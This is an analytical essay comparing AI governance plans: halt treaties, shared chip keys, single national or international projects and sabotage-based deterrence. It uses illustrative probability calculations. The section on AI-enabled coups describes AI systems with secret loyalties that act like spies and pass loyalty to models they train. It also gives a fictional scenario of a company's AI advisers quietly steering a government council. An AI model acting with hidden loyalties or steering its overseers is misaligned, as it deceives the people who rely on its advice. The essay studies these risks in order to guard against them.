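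MIRI wants AI development to stop first. It considers this path, which its *Summary* (2026) calls "Off Switch and Halt", the most viable of four. The *Summary* also lists authoritarianism and the permanent lock-in of harmful values among the disasters any plan must avoid.

Plan A therefore spreads power more widely at the start, because several companies keep building and each government deals with its own, but it gets harder to sustain. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that during the 2030s more and more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and software to set off a very fast feedback loop in AI research, an accumulated potential that Forethought calls "dry tinder". A defector could use all the banned software techniques at once and might have superintelligence within a week, so anyone who feared this would be tempted to defect first.

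MIRI's draft would allow less buildup of the chips and research findings that could make a sudden advance possible, because it restricts research and lets the council limit chip production. This would require closer control of scientists and factories. The two plans would become more alike once the council began to approve larger training runs. It would then be managing a slow advance much like Plan A's, except that permission would come from a joint body instead of national ones.

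### Does a halt spread power or concentrate it?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the central chip registers and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that doing nothing is worse. Without a halt, a private company would probably build superintelligence first, with little public oversight, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. If the system obeyed them, they might gain unrivaled economic or military power. A halt would prevent this because nobody would have such a system, and it would give legislatures and courts years to prepare.

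The first part of this case is strong if superintelligence is near and would be decisive, since a council of two governments is a wider group than ten people in one company. The second part is weaker because time helps only if institutions use it, and a treaty against new models does not make them do so. The treaty also does not stop a government from using existing AI systems to replace disloyal officials or watch its citizens.

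In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi says the strongest and loudest objection to the plan is that the threat isn't real, so nobody should make large sacrifices to avoid it. If superintelligence is not near, then in the terms of the first section *q* would equal *p*, and a halt would add the new risk *r* with no benefit to offset it. Two governments would still have gained a veto over a whole field of science.

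The length of a halt also matters because the risk of abuse accumulates. Suppose, as an invented figure, that there is a 1% chance each year that the people who run the halt turn it into a means of permanent control. The total chance is then about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty. Supporters of a halt that lasts decades need to argue either that the yearly risk is very low or that the danger without a halt is very high.

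In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire because safety researchers would have to work with weaker models than the ones they need to understand, and development would move underground or to countries with looser rules. She added that progress could be sudden when it resumed, leaving immense power with one or a few AI systems, and Forethought later made a similar argument.

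MIRI's draft answers each of Belrose's points, but not equally well. Safety researchers could still study today's models, but they could not test their ideas on anything stronger. The draft proposes export bans and, as a last resort, force to keep AI development from moving abroad. It proposes research bans and limits on chip production to prevent a sudden jump in capabilities. These measures may well work, but they give the council more to control. Strict controls require the concentration of authority that critics fear, but without them a pause is likely to backfire in the ways Belrose described.

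### Watching chips and watching people

Critics of Plan A called its chip rules "Orwellian" and a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the aim is for America and China to know where all the AI chips are, so that neither has to trust the other. The blog discloses in *Introducing Plan A* that its author wrote some of the plan's text, so its defense of the plan is not independent.

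Under MIRI's draft, chip inspectors would rarely have a reason to enter anyone's home, at least at first, because very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. They would mostly visit companies, as inspectors already visit nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Searching for smaller clusters would be more intrusive. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and say the search may become quite difficult below 100. The police would then have to rely on sales records, informants and raids.

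Restricting research would require inspectors to watch people. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that a few hundred of them may be critical. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked close to them, track their job changes, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also proposes that inspectors work inside laboratories, where they could question staff and examine research projects.

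A ban on AI research would have a partial precedent in American law, which has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. An AI ban would apply the same idea to a field that is already largely public and employs far more people.

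The draft treaty bans retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and promises asylum to them and their families. But it also lets a researcher's own government sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials. A scientist who knows of a secret state project is unlikely to mention it with that state's officials in the room. The treaty would also give an authoritarian government a respectable reason to keep files on its scientists.

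Governments would face looser rules themselves. Data centres important to national security, such as those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies, could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Neither great power would be likely to sign without this concession, but monitoring would then be weakest for the computers best suited to repression.

The surveillance a halt needs depends partly on when it begins. Barnett, also of MIRI, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Once someone has trained a model that can automate AI research, inspectors must also watch small clusters and check what people run on them. They would have to do this even if the model were deleted, because nobody could prove that no copy was left. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem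 capable enough to require such checks. A year later METR attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI, so a halt that began now might already need them.

### Who can end a halt

Someone must also have the authority to lift the restrictions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes relaxing a halt, for instance by raising the compute limit in steps, from ending it outright. Finke surveyed eight international agreements or pairs of agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found no clause that ends an agreement once it has achieved its purpose. The exit clauses mainly cover members that want to leave early.

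Each condition for lifting a halt would give somebody power. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it would encourage companies to prepare for a race and to lobby just before the vote on renewal. A council of scientists might judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to be bound by its views. If the rule required a period without serious AI incidents, anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could do so by causing an incident. If the halt could end only after certain countries had set up a joint laboratory, each of them could keep it in force by refusing to take part.

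Finke recommends an initial five-year halt, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for going further. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, and the members would then have to accept them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

| | MIRI's draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years |
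| Who sets the conditions for going further | The Executive Council, by consensus | A new organisation proposes, the members agree |
| If they cannot agree | The halt continues | The halt ends, unless they agree to two more years |
| Notice for leaving | 12 months, and the leaver gives up its larger clusters | 4 months, in extraordinary circumstances |

The third row matters most because it determines who has more bargaining power. If the halt continues by default, whoever is content with it can refuse every proposal to end it. China might be content if the halt kept America from extending its lead, and so might a company that owns one of the best existing models, if it had influence over its government. If the halt ends by default, the most impatient member has the advantage, because it can refuse an extension and start racing again.

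Finke arrived at a four-month notice period for withdrawing from the treaty by imagining an outsider that had bought enough chips to reach the treaty's limit and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. But the short notice period would let members abandon each other just as quickly. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

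Formal limits on leaving would probably bind weak countries more than strong ones. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 when it wanted missile defences. Russia suspended its participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Even North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, although many states don't recognise its withdrawal.

### Keys to one another's chips

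Technology could make leaving much harder. In what Finke describes as the more favourable case, members jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any member can stop development by withholding its key. Finke's recommendations assume that no such system exists. Scher and colleagues leave such a system out of their draft but list it among the options for countries that worry about withdrawals. In one version, the United States and China would each install a switch that could permanently shut down the other's clusters. In another, new chips would run on renewable licences that several countries had to approve.

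This would spread the power to enforce more evenly than anything else in these plans, because a small country's key would stop a chip as surely as a superpower's. But the more countries hold keys, the more often someone will refuse. Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance of withholding its key in any year. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^*n*:

| Holders | Chance of a stoppage in a year, if one refusal is enough | If two refusals are needed |
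|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |

Over a five-year term, the chance of at least one stoppage would be about 40% if two parties could stop AI and 92% if ten could. The more parties hold this power, the harder it is to keep permission to run AI. The same arithmetic applies to lifting a halt by consensus. If each member independently has an 80% chance of judging it safe to go on, the chance that all of them agree is 64% with two members and only 11% with ten.

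A key-holder could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. If hospitals and banks depended on these chips, it could threaten to withhold its key to get its way in a trade dispute. Requiring two refusals would lower the risk a great deal. As the last column shows, ten holders would then cause about as many stoppages as two do when one refusal is enough. The two-refusal rule would work less well than the table suggests if the holders were allies who tended to refuse together. It would also take away the ability to refuse alone, which is what makes the scheme attractive to a small country.

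### How good are the safeguards?

Dividing control of a halt among several bodies helps only if they are independent of each other. In MIRI's draft, the council appoints the head of the technical body, can dismiss that person and can veto the body's decisions, so the technical body is a poor check on the council. The rivalry between the council's two members, the United States and China, is a much better check, because each country's intelligence agencies have strong reason to expose a secret data centre in the other. This rivalry protects each government from the other, but it does little for third countries when both powers want the same thing, or for a Chinese or American scientist whose own government misuses the treaty at home.

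Al Ramiah and colleagues would give other countries more say. They propose a global oversight council to set rules for chip exports, which national agencies would enforce. They suggest that the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could convene it. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so Beijing would see a council convened by either as a rich countries' cartel. A United Nations council would include everyone, but getting so many governments to agree would again be difficult.

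End dates are a better safeguard, provided the halt lapses when nobody acts. Under MIRI's draft, the director-general may tighten a compute limit or redefine restricted research immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. The treaty as a whole has no such limit, and its review conferences cannot end it. Finke's five-year term puts an end date on the entire halt, but one member could then end a halt that is still needed by refusing to extend it.

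The draft is uneven on transparency. A state that attacks a data centre must explain the attack publicly, but the technical body need not publish how many training runs it refused, whom its inspectors interviewed or why it banned a line of research. Only governments can raise a formal dispute, so a company or researcher who thought a refusal unjust would need a government to take up the case. Requiring the body to publish refusals, with sensitive details kept secret, and creating a tribunal to hear appeals would not make the treaty much less effective.

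### Getting Washington and Beijing to agree

Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt, and President Trump has since dismissed the danger. They suggest building up to a halt in stages. In 2024 the two countries agreed to restrict how much control AI could have over nuclear weapons. A first stage could add a joint declaration on responsible AI, with a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or election systems. Inspections and limits on training would come later.

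Other proposals would start with a domestic slowdown. In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but AI Futures Project says in *How to pace the US frontier* that the reverse order may be better in practice. An American slowdown would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from American models. AI Frontiers suggests that the United States slow down first and offer China a reciprocal audit. The audit would require less trust than a promise, but the plan still depends on an American government that wants to slow down.

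The blog Continuations makes an economic case for a negotiated pause. AI companies' revenue could catch up with their spending, China would have time to depend less on exports, and the United States could fix its energy policy. The blog argues that every participant would benefit and that other nations, being far behind, should be invited to join the treaty. Nations that join a finished treaty have little say in its terms. They would have more if they bargained before the United States and China agreed on a text, while chipmaking still depended on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

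## Confining frontier development to a single project

A complete halt would stop safety researchers from working with stronger models. Many restriction plans therefore make an exception that lets development above some threshold continue, but only in one approved place. Carlsmith gives two practical reasons for wanting a regime to have some way to approve new models. Countries are less likely to join one that can only prohibit them, and a halt of several decades would probably break down, so someone has to make progress on safety while it lasts.

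Delay also leaves people exposed to risks that superintelligence might remove. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and a 0.75% yearly risk of death for the average person. If safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would have to cut the danger from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks delay could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades. Somebody therefore has to keep deciding whether to extend the delay, and under a single-project plan that may be the body that builds the models.

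### Who would own and run it

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review several treaty proposals that reserve the largest training runs for an international institution. Tolga Bilge's proposal would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would give a Multinational AGI Consortium everything above 10^24. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.)

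Bilge would also ban training runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even in the joint laboratory. That is slightly more compute than GPT-4 took, and less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The laboratory could study models that companies have already surpassed, but it could not use today's amounts of compute to develop more advanced ones. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others sets limits by risk instead of FLOP. A joint lab would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody would develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

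A narrower plan leaves out America's rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get access in tiers while the United States leads. The narrowest version is an American government project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers, without endorsing such a project, how to make it safer.

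| | Treaty laboratory or consortium | US-led allied partnership | US national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Member states together | The US, its allies and companies, as investors | The US government |
| Staff | Researchers from member states | Company and allied researchers, under American security rules | Government employees and contractors, many from today's AI companies |
| Direction | Member states, under an agreed voting rule | The US government, which consults the others | The US government, with a safety board that can refuse permission |
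| Use of the result | Members, on agreed terms | All partners, with the US first | Whomever the US government admits |

The entries for the treaty laboratories are based on their being international institutions. Their members would still have to negotiate voting rules and terms of access, which matter more than whether a laboratory is called international. Belfield lists three voting rules for a joint project: consensus, one vote per state, or votes weighted by contributions. If a treaty laboratory required consensus, any member could block a training run. Under one vote per state, many small countries could outvote the United States and China, which would presumably have supplied most of the money and expertise. Weighted votes would give those two countries control.

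Forethought has discussed Intelsat, the international commercial satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model for a single AI project. An American company began with about 61% of Intelsat's votes, but the permanent agreement of 1973 limited any member to 40%. A US-led AI project could similarly begin under American control and share it later. However, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a competing organisation, and China might also refuse to join a project that began under American control. Voting shares would also matter much more in an AI project than they did in Intelsat. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI becomes in effect a world government.

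### From four projects to one

Belfield's partnership would not ban private frontier models, but chip companies would sell their best chips to it first, or only to it, and other companies could buy the previous generation later. He acknowledges that power over AI is already heavily concentrated and that this would concentrate it further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

Belfield defends this by comparing it with where the market is heading. If a frontier training cluster comes to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, very few organisations will be able to afford one, whatever governments do. He then ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The national project ranks last on resistance to misuse, because one government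 could turn it against its own democracy. The rankings are Belfield's judgements, and he says he doesn't aim to settle the debate.

Belfield's partnership would spread some of the four powers more widely than others. The power to use AI could stay widely spread, because licensed companies in each member country might adapt the model and sell access to it. The power to build would belong to one organisation, and the power to permit would belong largely to Washington, since Belfield thinks the allies would probably have no formal votes. They could object, or leave and take their resources with them. The threat to leave is serious in principle, because the project would need Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and Belfield doubts that they could manage without it.

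Allies would help most in preventing secret plans. Belfield argues that an American president would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack using advanced AI if several governments and companies had to know about the training run. That would reassure China to some extent and protect Americans from their own president. But this protection depends on how much access the allies have, and Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States, under American security.

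### Why permission and building merge between rivals

A national regulator can approve AI models without building any. Carlsmith argues that this separation tends to break down between rival states, and his argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To approve the next model, an evaluator has to see the developer's case that it is safe, which may reveal secret training methods.
2. The United States and China would not trust any international body to keep those secrets, since some of its staff might work for the other side.
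3. Each would assume that the other was running a hidden AI programme, which any leaked method would speed up.
4. So if rivals want to approve new models together, they must share their methods openly. Otherwise one side must become strong enough to impose its own rules.
5. In either case, the people who give permission also control the technology.

The first step is much more convincing for strong models than for weak ones. If testers find that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, they can approve it on that count without knowing how its developers trained it. More capable models will start to show such dangerous abilities, and the evaluator will then need reasons to believe that the model won't misuse them. Test scores alone cannot provide those reasons. As Scholefield and colleagues report, the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system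 as safe. The problem is worse if developers need approval before training, because there is no finished model to test and the evaluator can examine only the training plan, which contains the developers' secrets.

There is historical evidence for the second step. In the 1990s American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. An AI inspector would be even harder to trust, because a better training method may be short enough to memorise. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency tried to remove the need for trusted nuclear inspectors by developing devices that would measure a warhead and show only whether it passed, but governments never put them into use. A comparable device for AI would be even harder to build, because a warhead contains a measurable amount of plutonium, whereas nobody has found a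 physical quantity that shows an AI model is safe.

The third step, how much a leak matters, depends on the hidden programme's compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a programme with a tenth of a paused leader's compute catches up in a little over two years. If it steals methods that make training four times as efficient, it catches up in about 11 months. A programme with a thousandth of the leader's compute would still need more than five years after the same theft. Strict chip controls therefore make it less risky to show secrets to an evaluator.

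Carlsmith also considers whether the secrets would stay safe even without inspections. According to Belfield, in 2024 no AI company had security good enough to reliably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. If Chinese spies can already read an American lab's methods, showing them to a Chinese inspector gives away less. But a government that believed this would probably try to fix its security before admitting inspectors.

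The fourth step is the weakest, because it leaves out an arrangement like Plan A, in which each country's regulator could examine its own companies' secrets while foreign inspectors checked only the compute. Several companies could then keep building, and no international body would own a model. But each government would have to trust its rival's judgement about safety. The US, for example, would know that a Chinese training run had used 10^26 FLOP, but not whether the Chinese regulator had approved it carelessly.

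Better verification could therefore break the chain for compute well before it does for safety. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the US government to start developing ways to check compliance with an AI treaty before it needs one. Since the checking technology reveals little about frontier models, rivals could work on it together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 when they tested methods of measuring each other's nuclear explosions. She cites an estimate that building convincing prototypes of chips that enforce agreed rules would take about 18 months of concerted work.

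Checking safety might require an AI evaluator. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted verification as a possible solution but doesn't specify a design. In one possible design, a model in a sealed data centre would read an American company's secrets, return a yes or no, and then be erased. Both governments would first have to be confident that neither had trained the evaluator to favour its own side, and nobody can yet rule out a well-hidden bias of this kind.

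The fifth step also doesn't fully follow, because two countries could share every training technique and still run separate laboratories that compete on data, chips and products. The leader would lose its advantage in algorithms, which Carlsmith expects its security agencies to resist, but neither country would have the only frontier model. The step is much stronger when one side dominates, as in Belfield's partnership, where the same coalition would build the leading model and use its control of chips to decide who else could try to build one.

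### One set of people to capture

Anyone who wants to seize power with AI needs control of systems that others cannot match. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three dangers. Loyal AI could replace soldiers and officials, the heads of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, and a few senior people could keep for themselves the best AI for designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. According to Forethought's summary of the report, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A national project would put all three groups in the same organisation.

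Secret loyalties are particularly hard to guard against when there is only one project. 80,000 Hours explains that an AI with a secret loyalty would behave as expected while working for someone else, much like a human spy, and could pass its loyalty on to the models it helped to train. The best tool for detecting such a loyalty might be an equally capable model from an unrelated developer, which would not exist under a single project.

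80,000 Hours also gives a hypothetical example of how a company might capture a government project without a coup. In 2029, Apex AI automates AI research. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a council with nine seats. Apex gets only three seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to stop Apex from merging with its main competitor, the council's models predict economic collapse, and he gives up. By 2035 the executives could seize the council openly, but they don't need to, because their systems write and assess most of its proposals.

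The scenario is fictional and assumes that officials would accept advice from a single supplier on whether to restrain that supplier. But governments do sometimes depend on contractors to this extent. Limiting Apex to a third of the seats would not have helped, because its influence came from what the other six members read.

Several projects give plotters more targets. Suppose, to use invented figures, that insiders have a 5% chance of capturing each of four companies over some period, and a 2% chance of capturing a single, better guarded project. The chance that at least one of the four is captured is 18.5%, so if any one company were enough to take over the country, the single project would be much safer. If plotters needed at least two companies to overcome the rest, their chance would be only 1.4%, and four companies would be slightly safer. But the 1.4% assumes that plotters would have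 to capture each company separately. A president who could force all four to obey at once would face little more resistance from them than from one.

The case against a single project depends on whether, if there were several developers and one was captured, the others could resist it. They could if they were only a few weeks behind and had enough chips, as is true of the leading American companies now. They might not be able to if one developer had gained a large lead by automating its research, and in that case the country would already have something close to a single project, without the public oversight an official one could have.

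### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for an American government project. The most important is a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would legally bind the project. Researchers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before training it, before using it internally and before giving it wider permissions. Any technician could briefly stop a training run, but longer stops would need approval from more senior people.

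She would add protected channels for dissent, through which a representative could speak for an anonymous employee. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the risk of each step. The division tracking foreign progress would be separate from the people building the AI, so that nobody could exaggerate a Chinese threat to justify rushing. The last two features are the verification research and a plan for automated research, with limits on AI systems' authority.

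Most of these features protect against accidents, and Hastings-Woodhouse says that concentration of power is beyond her scope. The board would decide whether a model was safe to train or use, but would stay out of strategic decisions as far as possible. She keeps its remit narrow partly to prevent the board itself from becoming too powerful. That is reasonable, but a model could pass every safety test and still help a president spy on the opposition, so somebody else has to control what the government does with it.

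Her models for the board include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a nuclear safety board whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three of the five from one party. But in 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and about 17 inspectors general. If a president can remove the people who oversee the project, they offer little protection against a president who wants to misuse it. Congress could make them harder to remove, but the courts might not uphold such a law.

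She does ask the project to prepare for an internal coup, which she thinks might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention would work only if the armed forces did not depend on the project's AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, but a single project would make this impossible for frontier models. The armed forces could still use older models from other developers, though these would be less capable.

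Their other recommendations would also work in a single project, which could have rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and a duty to share its best systems with several institutions. If Congress and the courts had the same models as the president, they could at least check the advice he received, though a secret loyalty in those models would mislead all three. Belfield also mentions jointly held chip keys, like those proposed for an international halt, and Congress or an allied government could hold one of them. This would stop a small group from secretly training a new model, but not from misusing an existing one.

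### Whether one public project is easier to check

Supporters of centralisation can reply that private companies have weaker safeguards than these. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and AI companies decide how much their embedded evaluators may see. A law could give a public project's inspectors full access. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to cover, and a single project could apply one set of rules for when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a key advantage, because no company could gain by being less careful than the others, although a race with China could still put pressure on the project.

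Public ownership would not guarantee oversight. Belfield points out that officials hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice-president. An AI project would probably be much harder to hide, since it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and its data centres would be visible from space, but secrecy rules could still keep the public from learning what its models could do. Dissent would also be harder. An engineer who objects to what one company is doing can now join a competitor, while an engineer in the only permitted project would have to leave frontier AI and could face prosecution under the secrecy rules for explaining why.

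*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), a note from Forethought, weighs these and other considerations. A single project would give spies fewer targets and end racing between Western companies. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. A faster American project might get far enough ahead to relax, or it might frighten Beijing into speeding up. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also make the project slower, not faster. The note concludes that nobody can say with confidence whether centralisation would be good, but tentatively judges it bad because it would concentrate power.

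That judgement seems right while several American developers remain within weeks of one another. The security argument doesn't require a merger, because a government that can protect one project from foreign spies can probably protect two or three. The government could also impose many of Hastings-Woodhouse's rules on separate companies. The case for a single public project becomes strong if one private company is about to pull far ahead, because the country would then have one project either way, and a board with legal powers would be better than none. But this would be hard to detect in time, and the leading company might be the only one that knew.

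## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to sabotage it instead of negotiating a treaty. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could have answered a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker.

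### Why rivals would interfere

The argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) starts from the fear that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to come from "intelligence recursion", their term for the feedback loop that arises when AI research runs without people. The developer might also lose control of the resulting system, so even its allies would have reason to object.

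States also have the means to interfere, at least for now. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that builders cannot easily hide them underground. Most labs guard their secrets poorly. The chip supply chain is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to stay ahead.

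A state would normally start by spying on a rival's project, then disrupt it with cyberattacks or corrupt its models, and attack the data centres or the chip supply only in an extreme case. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar pattern of escalation and suggests that a regime of deterrence by sabotage may arise by default. If governments expect their rivals to escalate, they may hold back their own developers without any attack taking place.

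Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states tell one another which projects would provoke them, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also recommend that states avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and let rivals verify where chips are and inspect data centres with the help of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that such a regime would last for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

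In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper doesn't make clear whether it predicts MAIM or recommends it. This matters for judging the scheme because a policy of threatening sabotage creates much of the danger of war if states would otherwise leave each other's labs alone. If states will sabotage each other's projects anyway, that danger exists without the policy, and agreed warnings and inspections could only reduce it.

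*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists precedents for such sabotage: the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They show that states will sabotage a rival's weapons programme when they are frightened enough. But North Korea got nuclear weapons anyway, Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and none of the three targets was a great power with a nuclear arsenal, as the United States and China both are.

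### Who gains and who loses

If MAIM worked, no state could become the sole owner of superintelligence. It would shift some power from the leading country to countries that are behind. Russia, for example, builds no frontier models, but its spies, hackers and missiles would give it a say in how fast American companies may go. Every state that could damage a foreign project and survive the response would have the power to enforce. Together, these states would also have the power to permit, because a project could go ahead only if all of them tolerated it.

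Few states could sabotage a rival's AI project or protect their own from sabotage. Brazil and Nigeria, for example, could neither stop an American project nor defend one of their own. MIRI's draft treaty would also give a few governments a veto, but it would at least put their powers in writing and let other members send recommendations. MAIM in its simplest form would have no written agreement for other states to appeal to.

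AI companies would lose power to their own governments. If a foreign state might treat a training run as an act of war, the developer's government would have a strong reason to decide whether the run goes ahead. The decision would probably fall to security agencies, which would rely mainly on secret intelligence about what rivals would tolerate. Voters could hardly judge that limit, because their government would deliberately keep it vague.

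The paper's nonproliferation policy would help limit how many governments can deter others by threatening sabotage, and would widen the gap between them and everyone else. Officials would track advanced chips somewhat like the materials for nuclear weapons. Developers would have to guard the weights of their most capable models and build safeguards into the services they sell. The policy aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, unlike American export controls, which mainly target China. But a country without chips or strong models cannot easily learn to build advanced AI, and would also find it harder to develop the cyber weapons needed to threaten other countries' AI.

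Under competitiveness, a companion policy to MAIM, each state would strengthen itself within that group, for instance by making chips at home and attracting foreign AI scientists. Domestic factories would make a country less dependent on Taiwan but would also remove a weak point that its rivals could threaten. Wildeford and Delaney support both companion policies but doubt MAIM itself.

They also point out that MAIM would lock in the present balance of power, and that Americans may not want to give up the chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. Countries outside the group, by contrast, complain that this balance would leave them with little say. Like a treaty, a balance between governments also doesn't restrain what any of them does at home.

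### When a threat deters

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that the threat may not deter a determined state. If a rival destroys its AI project, the state is in roughly the same position as if it had given the project up, so it may as well try.

A simple calculation shows what this objection depends on. Suppose a state values a successful bid for superintelligence at 100, an attempt that rivals sabotage at −20, and restraint at 0. These payoffs are invented. If *s* is the chance that rivals both detect the attempt and stop it, trying is worth

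100(1 − *s*) − 20*s* = 100 − 120*s*.

The threat deters the state only if this is below zero, which requires *s* to exceed about 83%. If rivals have a 60% chance of detecting the attempt and a 70% chance of stopping it once detected, *s* is only 42%, and trying is still worth about 50. To reach 83%, rivals would need to detect about 91% of attempts and stop about 91% of those they detect.

The result depends heavily on how much a failed attempt costs:

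| Value of a sabotaged attempt | Chance of detection and stopping needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| −20 | 83% |
| −100 | 50% |
| −500 | 17% |

The top row represents Rehman and colleagues' objection. The bottom row might represent missile strikes and a wider war, which would deter even if they were fairly unlikely. But the state also has to believe that its rival would go that far. If the rival has a 60% chance of detecting the attempt and the state sees only a 20% chance that the rival would then launch missiles, the combined chance is 12%, which is too low to deter the state even if every missile hits. The threat of covert sabotage is easy to believe, but sabotage does the target little harm, and a threat to do great harm with missiles is hard to believe.

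Restraint may also be worth less than 0. A state that expects its rival to build superintelligence in secret might value holding back at −50. If a sabotaged attempt is still worth −20, no threat of sabotage could deter that state, because even certain sabotage would be better than holding back and losing. Deterrence therefore also requires assuring each state that the others are holding back, which is why the inspections matter as much as the threats.

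Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that tries anyway. Sabotage would slow the state down, and protecting the project would use up its resources. If threats focused on recursion, the state might choose a less dangerous method. Its refusal to negotiate would also show other states what it intended. In the example, a 42% chance of sabotage still cuts the chance of success from 100% to 58%. But a state can rebuild a data centre and try again. With three independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 93%, so sabotage would do little more than delay it.

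### Seeing the threat in time

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable red line, clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it, and weapons that would survive to strike back. They find that MAIM has none of them in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM stops a project in advance instead of punishing an attack afterwards. A saboteur doesn't have to survive a first strike, and its victim doesn't have to know who attacked. This makes some of the seven features unnecessary, but a state still has to know when to act.

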